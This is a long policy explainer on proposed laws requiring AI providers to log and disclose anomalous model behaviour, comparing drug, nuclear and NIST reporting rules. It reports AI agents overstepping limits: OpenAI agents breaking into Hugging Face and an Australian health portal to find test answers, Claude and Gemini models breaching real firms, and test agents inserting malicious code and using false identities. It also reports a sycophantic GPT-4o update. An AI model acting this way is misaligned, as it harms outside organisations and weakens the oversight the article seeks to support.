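# Mandatory logging and disclosure of anomalous behaviour by large AI providers

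## Background: the providers, the terms and the incidents of 2026

Mandatory logging and disclosure of anomalous behaviour is a proposed legal duty on companies that build and run large AI models. These companies would have to keep records that show what a model did, and tell people outside the company when a model behaves in a way that nobody intended and nobody can yet explain. Parts of the duty already exist in European law and in the laws of a few American states. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, reported for Reuters that the United States has no broad requirement for developers to make dangerous model behaviour public when it has not yet caused concrete harm.

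American lawmakers have argued over stronger controls since July 2026, when OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By the end of September, the public also knew of break-ins by Anthropic and Google models, and of an earlier one by an OpenAI agent at an Australian government health portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis at the end of November, says that the companies still decide what to report, when and how.

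### The parties and the terms

The company that trains a model is its *developer*. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic develops Claude and Google develops Gemini. The *host* is the cloud company whose computers the model runs on. Google hosts its own models, while other developers rent machines. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. *Provider* here means a developer or host that serves models at large scale, though some statutes use the word more narrowly. *Outside evaluators* are the firms and research groups that test a model for its developer or examine afterwards what it did. They were involved in three of the four cases below.

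A hypothetical hotel chain lets an AI system answer its guests' email. The hotel chain is the deployer. It pays a developer for the model, which runs on a host's computers. The system is an *agent*, meaning it pursues a task over many steps using tools, here a mailbox and the reservation system. A guest asks to move a booking by one night. The agent moves it, then cancels eleven other bookings for the same week. Nobody requested the cancellations, and neither the hotel chain nor the developer can explain them.

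This is *anomalous behaviour*, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the provider has documented or intended and that the provider cannot yet explain. It is also an *incident*, because the cancellations did harm. An event is also an incident if the system crosses a limit that people have set for it, whether or not it causes harm. If a clerk had caught the cancellations before they took effect, the event would have been a *near miss*, one that could have caused harm but did not.

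Anyone who wants to know what went wrong needs the *activity log*, a time-ordered record of the system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings. In the hotel case, this includes the guest's message, the agent's standing instructions and every command sent to the reservation system. The log may also hold the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The *retention period* is how long the host keeps these records. If the host deletes logs after thirty days and the eleven guests complain only when they arrive six weeks later, the records needed to explain the error will probably be gone. A *preservation duty* would forbid a company to delete relevant records once it knew or suspected that something had happened.

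### To record, to report, to disclose

People who call for "transparency" about such events often run three duties together.

A duty to record applies before anything has gone wrong, and it has to cover ordinary runs as well as strange ones, since nobody can tell in advance which log will matter. The duty alone does not ensure that anyone reads the log, which in the hotel's case could stay on the host's disks unopened until it expired.

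Under a duty to *report*, an event obliges the company to notify a regulator, which may keep the notice confidential. *Public disclosure* releases information to everyone, including customers, journalists, competitors and anyone looking for a weakness to exploit. A regulator can act on a report that the public never sees. A company can also publish a good deal without satisfying its regulator, much as happened after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published a long technical account in August and had also reported the event to the AI Office, the European Union body that oversees the most powerful general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged what it had received insufficient and opened an investigation.

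A law can also require notice to the people affected, either as part of a duty to report or separately. All fifty American states, for example, have data-breach statutes that require companies to notify individuals when certain kinds of their personal information leak, and in some cases the company must tell a regulator as well. In the Australian case below, the affected party was a government agency, and the most visible failure was in the notice to that agency.

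### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found and stopped an intrusion into part of its production systems earlier that week. An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement and had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was responsible.

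Five days later OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been running them through an internal test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and concluded that the models had gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

OpenAI's later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the fullest set of dates. It places the main steps of the intrusion on 11 and 12 July. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the company's agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. It reports that OpenAI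 learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. OpenAI was quick to disclose its role, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and OpenAI could hardly have kept its part quiet for long.

The date of discovery is also open to argument. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been instances of unauthorised internet access. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after its agents caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stated more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The date matters for the design of a reporting duty, because a deadline triggered by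 harm to an outsider would have started running on 11 July, whereas one triggered by unintended behaviour would have started about six weeks earlier, when a report might still have helped Hugging Face.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the event at OpenAI's request and published 91 pages of analysis on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out most of the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, as well as the observations of late May. Outside evaluators who have no legal right to the records examine whatever period the developer chooses.

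### The Medicare portal

The Australian case happened before the Hugging Face attack and became known because of it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent working on a question about public medical spending gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agency Services Australia runs this website, which gives researchers aggregate figures from the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed material that included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached patient records. Some media outlets reported that the agents had breached several government sites, but Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the contacts with the other sites looked "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

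Neither side noticed the activity at the time. OpenAI found it in a review of past model behaviour that began after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented the case by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The article reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI therefore had sufficient records to find the activity, but nobody there did so for almost two months.

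OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later during a routine check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline the same evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the first access and OpenAI's email. It also quotes the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, who conceded that her side could have managed the inbox better.

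On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases of model misalignment, with six examples. The Medicare case was not among them, possibly because the framework puts cases that affect a third party on a slower track. Two days later, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to release nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". By then a report to government had existed for eight days, and both its sender and its recipient had reasons to delay making it public.

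Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ended the silence about the breach on 24 September, Australian time, at a press conference in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all." He added that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The delay after 12 August was partly a choice, because OpenAI has admitted that it waited to complete its internal investigation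 when it should have shared preliminary findings.

### Anthropic, Google and the tests run by Irregular

The other two cases involve the same evaluator, Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that tests models for several developers. In the spring of 2026, some of its tests led models into the systems of real companies.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If that was the first Anthropic heard of it, the company published within days. Anthropic later reported a fourth case, after one of its researchers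 had resigned over safety concerns.

Google received the same warning at the end of July and published nothing. In May its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test that should have involved only a simulated one. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (Anews, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that Google confirmed the events on Friday 18 September, after the newspaper asked about them that week. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google was by then one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse.

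Google argued that the case did not warrant public disclosure because no harm had resulted. Its spokesperson said that the model had "acted appropriately", since by Google's account it broke off each intrusion on realising that the systems were real. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, replied that models were going beyond their bounds and carrying out actual attacks, whatever they did next. Cable's argument seems stronger. The model's restraint is a good sign, but nobody can verify it without the log, and if a company stays silent because its model behaved well, only the company can judge whether it did. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google "notified authorities", without specifying which ones or when. If so, Google reported the events to authorities but left public disclosure to the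 press.

### How long each case took

In the table, the discovery date is the day the developer learned that its model was involved in the event, and the disclosure date is the day the public learned this.

| Case | Event | Developer learned | Public learned | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–12 July | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | 9 days | 1 day |
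| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September, from the prime minister | Up to 55 days | At least 43 days (29 to the agency's inbox) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Late July, if from Irregular | 30 July, from Anthropic | About three to four months for the earliest | Days |
| Three companies (Google) | May | End of July | 18 September, from Google after a press enquiry | Two to three months | About seven weeks |

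These four cases became public, so they cannot show how many others there are or how long those take. Public anger has focused on the last column, especially the Medicare and Gemini entries. In every row, though, the longer wait came before the developer knew about the incident. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, however short, would have left the agents' visit to the Medicare portal unnoticed until August.

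## What counts as anomalous behaviour

A duty triggered by anomalous behaviour needs a definition precise enough for a provider to tell beforehand which events it covers, whereas a duty triggered by harm can rely on familiar evidence, such as a stolen file or a cancelled booking. The working definition, an unexplained departure from what the provider has documented or intended, is not yet precise enough for a statute. One vague sentence in a product document might count as documentation, and "explain" could mean anything from naming a likely cause to switching the behaviour on and off at will.

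### Anomalies, incidents, attacks and errors

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so, which includes near misses. They distinguish incidents from *issues* or flaws, which are conditions of a system that may later lead to an incident.

An event's effects do not settle whether it is anomalous. Suppose the hotel's engineers find that the agent cancelled the eleven bookings because a software update had swapped two date fields. The guests are no better off, but the cancellations turn out to have an ordinary cause. If the agent instead copied its notes into an empty folder every night, that would harm nobody, but the engineers might learn more from it than from the cancellations.

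Misuse and attacks differ from anomalies because a person's intention explains them. A guest who talks the agent into giving him a free suite has misused it. An outsider who hides an instruction in an email to make the agent forward the guest list has attacked it by *prompt injection*. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed two categories of AI incident: attacks, in which the AI is acted on, and misuse or malfunction, in which it acts. The second category is too broad for a duty to log and disclose anomalies because it groups deliberate misuse with behaviour that nobody intended.

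Ordinary errors are the largest group. For example, an agent might tell a guest that breakfast ends at ten when it ends at eleven. People expect language models to make such mistakes occasionally.

All these distinctions depend on the cause, which the provider may not know on the first day. Cancellations that follow a hidden instruction look the same in the reservation system as cancellations with no discoverable reason. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, similarly argues that events that look alike may need different investigations. The practical solution is to provisionally classify a departure as unexplained until the log shows an attack, a misuse or a plain fault.

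### Rare, undocumented or unexplained

Behaviour is anomalous only relative to a baseline. A regulator could base that baseline on the model's past behaviour, the provider's documents or the provider's understanding of what causes the model's behaviour.

A *statistical* test flags rare events. Software can run it over every interaction, and nobody has to foresee what might go wrong. It would probably flag an agent that cancels eleven bookings in a minute when it normally cancels two a day. But most rare events are innocent. A guest who writes in Faroese, for example, will also produce an unusual log. The test is weakest just after a release, when a new model has no baseline of its own. If a fault affects most conversations from the first hour, the test will miss it because the fault isn't rare.

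A *documentary* test compares behaviour with what the provider has written down. Developers publish two kinds of document that could be used for this, and they give different results. A *system card* describes how a model behaved in testing, including its known faults. A *behaviour specification*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how a model ought to behave. The false statement about breakfast breaches the specification but will surprise nobody who has read the card. A law that used only the specification would count every ordinary error as anomalous. The card is a better guide to what is surprising, but the provider writes it and could cover almost anything with a line about "occasional unexpected outputs".

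*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing a frontier model, the provider write a structured argument that the model poses no threat to national security, with evidence for each claim. For example, the provider might claim that the model cannot help a technically able person without security training find and exploit software weaknesses. This document would be harder to dilute, because a vague claim would not support the argument. Any event that weakens a claim would be an incident, which the provider would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. However, the scheme covers only extreme threats from publicly deployed systems, whereas the four cases of 2026 all arose in training or evaluation.

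An *explanatory* test counts behaviour as anomalous if the provider does not know its cause. It picks out the events a company can learn most from, including common ones that a statistical test would miss. Applied strictly, it would cover nearly everything a model does. Ortega notes that researchers cannot yet use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to obtain a reliable rationale for a given output. "Explained" therefore has to mean only that the provider has found a specific condition, such as a line in the prompt or a signal used in training, and has evidence that changing it changes the behaviour. "The model hallucinated" would not qualify, since it only renames the event. Without such a standard, a company could keep an event from counting as anomalous by quickly accepting a poor explanation.

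### Three American rules that rest on surprise

A company that tests a new drug on people in the United States usually keeps an *investigator brochure*, which describes what the trial's doctors should expect of the drug. Under the federal rule *IND safety reporting* (21 CFR 312.32), a reaction is "unexpected" if the brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or more general form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes, and a particular kind of stroke is unexpected if it lists only strokes in general. A reaction is also unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as occurring with the drug's class, not with the drug itself.

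The company must report an unexpected reaction only if it is also serious and some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. The company then has 15 calendar days from determining that the case qualifies, or seven days from first receiving the information if the unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening. It must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction that the brochure already lists. Under the rule, a report need not be an admission that the drug caused the reaction.

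Much of this would apply to AI, with the system card replacing the brochure. The specificity requirement would stop a provider from relying on a catch-all sentence. The filter for causation would matter less, because a log usually shows that the model acted, and only the reason is unclear. It would still matter when the alleged harm is to a user's state of mind.

The American rule for drug factories depends on whether a discrepancy can be explained. *Production record review* (21 CFR 211.192) requires a manufacturer to investigate any "unexplained discrepancy" in its production records, whether or not the batch has left the factory. This expressly includes a yield above or below the limits in the manufacturer's own records, so a statistical signal can start an investigation. The manufacturer must extend the investigation to other batches and products that the same fault may have affected,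 and record its conclusions and follow-up. The FDA, the American drug regulator, similarly advises that waste above the normal rate may call for an inquiry into its cause.

This paragraph of the rules creates a duty to investigate and record, but no duty to report. That makes a broad trigger practical, but a cursory investigation goes undiscovered until an inspector reads the file. *Production Record Review*, an analysis of the regulator's warning letters, found that the regulator cited this paragraph most often in fiscal year 2011, for failures to investigate thoroughly.

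For nuclear plants, the federal rule *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) gives operators eight hours to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". Operators judge this against the plant's safety analysis, which predicts how the plant would respond to particular faults.

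If nuclear plants had to report every unanalyzed condition, regardless of its effect on safety, they would have to report routine events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024) repeat an example that the Commission gave in 1983. When one component is out for maintenance and a trivial fault disables another, the combination may be one that nobody has studied. "Technically, this is an unanalyzed condition," the Commission wrote, but operators should report it only if the components are functionally related or the combination significantly compromises safety. The guidelines also exclude normal and expected wear.

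Nuclear plant operators once had a broader duty to report any condition "outside the design basis" of the plant. The NRC recommended dropping this requirement because it sometimes produced reports of events with little safety significance, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2000) deleted it. This is strong evidence against requiring AI providers to report behaviour solely because their documentation doesn't describe it. System cards are much less detailed than a reactor's safety analysis, so undocumented behaviour will be far more common.

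The nuclear guidelines are a less suitable model for deadlines. The deadline runs from "discovery", and if an operator cannot readily tell whether a condition is serious, discovery occurs only when the operator finishes evaluating it. The NRC wanted fewer reports that operators later retract. In one of its examples, tests suggested that a dozen more fuel elements might be leaking, but further analysis found another cause for the readings, so no report was due. The same rule could have excused OpenAI's four-week delay in the Medicare case, because the company was waiting for its own investigation to finish. The seven-day limit for drug trials, which starts when the information arrives, suits cases in which an outsider may be at risk.

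The nuclear rule also usefully covers behaviour that the operator does not understand. Once an operator has notified the NRC, it must immediately pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Under this provision, unexplained behaviour does not trigger the first notification, but the operator must report it in later ones.

### The control incident

The newest official definition directly concerns AI agents. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance defines a *control incident* as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has placed on the task, even implicitly, or the measures that maintain human oversight. The actions may occur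 in development, evaluation or use, and they need not affect outsiders. A *control near-miss* is an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without any break-in.

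Some control incidents are also anomalies, but the two have different criteria. To establish a control incident, an investigator must show that the agent crossed a limit and that nobody directed it to, though the cause may be well understood. Behaviour is anomalous only if its cause is unknown, but it can occur without crossing any limit, and even in a chatbot that takes no actions.

The agencies do not count an action as "uninstructed" if an adversary directed it, whether through prompt injection or a hidden trigger deliberately planted in the model. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises this exclusion. Parnes is a co-founder of a security vendor and so has an interest in a wider definition, but the criticism is fair where the duty is to notify. A company that has lost its data to an agent needs to be told even if somebody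 planted the instruction, and the agent's operator may take weeks to find out whether somebody did. The exclusion makes more sense for classifying causes afterwards.

### A definition that a regulator could apply

These precedents can be combined. Anomalous behaviour would be behaviour of a model, in testing or in use, that meets two conditions:

1. It is missing from the provider's current published description of the model, or exceeds the kind, severity or frequency described there, or crosses a limit that people have set for the task.
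2. When the provider confirms the behaviour, it cannot trace it to a specific cause.

For every confirmed case, the provider would have to keep the records, investigate and write up the result, as drug manufacturers do. It would have to report the case to the regulator only if the behaviour was also significant, meaning that it harmed someone, could foreseeably have done so, or weakened a control on which safety depends. If an explanation was found later, the provider would add it in a follow-up, and the original report would stand. Misuse, attacks and explained faults would fall outside the definition, though they might still have to be reported under laws on AI incidents or data breaches.

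### Five hard cases

The table applies the three tests, the control-incident category and the proposed definition to five cases.

| Case | Statistically unusual | Departs from documents or limits | Cause unknown at first | Control incident | Duty under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Tests before release gave no clear alarm | Yes | Yes | No, a chatbot's replies | Record and report |
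| Grok's political replies | Yes | Yes | Until xAI found the altered prompt | No, the prompt directed them | Record; report if unexplained when confirmed |
| Goblin metaphors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Record only |
| Limits crossed in British tests | No, about 8% of runs | Yes | Probably | Yes | Record and report |
| Known flaw that recurs | No | Only if worse or more frequent | No, unless the old explanation fails | Possibly | Depends on the change |

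On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". Its evaluations had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began the full rollback the next day.

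The specification shows that OpenAI did not intend this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, the term for such flattery. OpenAI conceded that its release notes had given too little information about the changes. The cause took longer to establish. In an early assessment on 2 May, the company said that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked useful alone but had together weakened the signal that held flattery in check. On the Sunday, the update therefore met both conditions of the definition, and its possible effect on vulnerable users made it significant.

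The testers' unease before the launch is harder to classify. A regulator could do little with a report that a model feels off, and having to send one might discourage companies from asking testers for their impressions. If companies only had to record the unease, it would take almost no effort, and the records would later show what the company knew when it chose to launch.

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours on 14 May 2025, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) reported xAI's explanation, given late the next day, that an employee had changed Grok's prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic.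 The change had bypassed xAI's review process.

The event would not be a control incident, because the model had followed its instructions. The replies were instructed whether an employee who acts without authority is the "operator" or an "adversarial source". They counted as anomalous until xAI found the altered prompt, and as the result of insider tampering after that. This is why "intended" has to refer to the company's approved intentions. Otherwise, whoever last edited the prompt could make any behaviour count as intended.

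A definition of anomalous behaviour can also be so broad that it covers harmless oddities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses, produced 66.7 per cent of the mentions. A reward signal in training had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and a feedback loop had spread them to other modes. The habit was unusual, undocumented and for a time unexplained, but regulators don't need a report of it. Investigating it was still worthwhile, because a more dangerous habit could spread between modes in the same way.

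Behaviour in a test should be judged against the scope of the exercise, since testers often switch off safeguards and ask for behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere. An agent that attacks a simulated target as instructed is not behaving anomalously. In July 2026, however, agents in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real online projects and people. Eurasia Review reports that one tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, but this was still an incident because the agents left the scope of the exercise. Saying that the agents were pursuing their task does not identify a specific cause, since it does not explain why they went beyond the exercise in those 10 runs and not in the other 112.

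A documentary test handles recurring known flaws worst, because it exempts any flaw listed in the system card from the duty. The drug-trial rule suggests counting a listed fault again when it becomes more severe or more frequent. Recurrence can also undermine an earlier explanation. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February 2025, three months before the replies about South Africa. The second event did not require a new theory of the model, but xAI did need to explain why its controls had failed twice. An anomaly rule would not cover that failure, so a regulator would also need incident reporting.

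### Why an automated flag should not trigger a report

Providers cannot read every conversation, so in practice software will find most candidates. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a provider handles one billion interactions a day and one in ten million is truly anomalous. That makes 100 anomalies a day. A detector with 99 per cent *sensitivity* finds 99 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.01 per cent of normal interactions, it produces about 100,000 false alarms:

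| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Normal (999,999,900) | about 100,000 | about 999,899,900 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the detector wrongly flags just one normal interaction in ten thousand, because normal interactions far outnumber anomalous ones. If each flag took a reviewer five minutes, the provider would need more than 1,000 people working full eight-hour days to keep up. A law that required a report for every flag would shift this work to the regulator and give it private conversations of about 100,000 people who had done nothing unusual.

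For half the flags to be real, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall about a thousandfold. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 98 true alarms and 10 false ones if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but two programs that read the same text are likely to share some mistakes. The assumed sensitivity is also probably too high, since nobody can measure how well a detector finds behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

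If agents cross limits in 8 per cent of runs, as they did in the British tests, the same detector applied to 10,000 runs would find about 792 of the 800 cases and raise about one false alarm. The 8 per cent rate comes from tests designed to draw out extreme capabilities and does not describe products in public use. Still, the calculation suggests that a flag could trigger a reporting deadline during high-risk testing, where anomalies are common and runs are few, long before it could do so for a public chatbot.

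A flag raised in public use should have a smaller legal effect. The provider would have to keep the relevant log and examine the flag within a fixed time, using sampling and further checks when there are too many flags to read. The reporting period would start when a person confirms significant behaviour that meets the definition. It would also have to start when the provider misses the deadline for examining a flag that later proves real, or companies could avoid reports by leaving flags unexamined. Providers would need to examine shifts in overall behaviour too, because some anomalies will never raise a flag. A single flattering answer from GPT-4o was unremarkable, and only a comparison across many conversations could have revealed the change in the model.

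## Which company in the supply chain holds the records

A developer is usually best placed to explain what its model did, but it often has no record of the event. Many customers use a model through a cloud company that does not pass their conversations on to the developer, and others download a model and run it themselves. Which company a law should require to keep records therefore depends on how the model reaches its user.

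### One email, three arrangements

In the hotel example, the hotel's software receives the guest's email, adds the agent's standing instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a short text request to move a particular booking. The hotel's software carries out the call in the reservation system, sends the result back to the model and waits for the next call. A single email can produce dozens of these exchanges.

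As the deployer, the hotel can record every step except any reasoning text the developer withholds. It is also the only company that can check whether the reservation system really cancelled the eleven bookings. Companies further up the chain see only the text that passes through the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, the tools Claude uses to operate a computer run in the customer's environment, and the screenshots and files stay there.

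In the simplest arrangement, the hotel buys access to the model from the developer, which receives every prompt and response and can store them. Some developers also run the agent's software for the customer, which gives them a much fuller log. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of such managed agents until the customer deletes them.

A hotel that already rents computers from Amazon might instead use Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that offers models from several developers. AWS then handles the prompts and responses, and the model's developer normally sees neither. Developers cannot access the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI access to prompts sent to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud.

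Which company has the records can depend on the service through which a model is sold. Claude is available on Amazon's cloud through the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data, and through Bedrock, where AWS does. Google Cloud also offers both an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed version. In Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, Anthropic processes the data for Claude, while Microsoft does so for OpenAI's models. A hotel guest with a complaint could not tell which company has the records, and the hotel's manager might have to check the contract.

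In the third arrangement, the hotel's engineers download a model with *open weights*, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on rented machines. The developer receives no data and may not know that the hotel exists. The host knows who pays, which machines are running and how much data leaves them, but it does not ordinarily read what they process. The only activity log is whatever the engineers decide to keep.

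### What the companies keep by default

A deployer that wants a log from its host usually has to switch it on. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Amazon Bedrock can log the full request and response, the time, the model and the caller's identity, but this logging is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it captures calls to only one of Bedrock's endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests). Google Cloud also leaves request-response logging off by default, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

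Providers keep separate logs to catch customers who misuse a model. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days for most uses of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Anthropic's documentation is less consistent. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, whereas its newer developer documentation says it does not retain conversations by default for most models. Microsoft stores samples of suspicious traffic for its staff to review. Its current description does not say how long it keeps them, but a Microsoft employee's forum answer, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), gave a maximum of 30 days.

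Amazon's terms depend on the model, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention* show. The table gives the default terms for text models in 2026. "Flagged" means a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, has marked the traffic as possible misuse.

| Service | Models | What the provider keeps | Maximum normal period | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI models | Logs of most use, which may include prompts and responses | 30 days | OpenAI |
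| Anthropic's API | Most Claude models | No conversations by default | None | None |
| Anthropic's API | Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2 | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Anthropic |
| Bedrock (AWS) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | None | None |
| Bedrock (AWS) | OpenAI models, except those with open weights | Flagged traffic | 30 days | AWS |
| Bedrock (AWS) | Claude Fable, versions 5 to 5.2 | All prompts and responses | 30 days | AWS |
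| Google Cloud | Most Gemini models | Flagged prompts | 90 days | Google |
| Google Cloud | Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Google |
| Azure (Microsoft) | OpenAI models | Samples of suspicious traffic | Not stated | Microsoft |

Logs of flagged traffic are of little use for investigating anomalies, because the classifiers are meant to detect customers who break the rules. The hotel broke no rules, so if its agent ran on an OpenAI model through Bedrock, the eleven cancellations would probably not be flagged, and AWS would keep no record of them. If the agent ran on the same model through Google Cloud, there would be a complete record for 30 days.

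Even a complete record might be deleted too soon. In three of the four cases of 2026, the developer took more than 30 days to learn what its model had done. A 30-day log of the visit to the Medicare portal would have expired on 18 July, two days before OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack, which gave it reason to review older runs. OpenAI found the visit because it had kept records of its own training and evaluation runs for longer. Records of customers' traffic are kept for the shorter periods in the table.

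### Stricter terms for the strongest models

Anthropic applies its 30-day rule to what it calls Covered Models, whose abilities go well beyond those of earlier generations and could do more damage if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated on 9 June 2026, to version 5.2 of each, designated on 9 November. If a customer's Bedrock settings forbid retention, AWS refuses that customer's requests to the Fable models.

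Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping data on the grounds that some attacks and espionage campaigns show up only when the company's classifiers compare many requests. The same reasoning applies to anomalies such as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

Google makes a similar distinction. It logs all traffic to outside models it designates "Advanced AI", including the Claude and GPT families in the table. For a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. It stores these logs in the customer's environment and may not have people read them if the customer has negotiated a master agreement.

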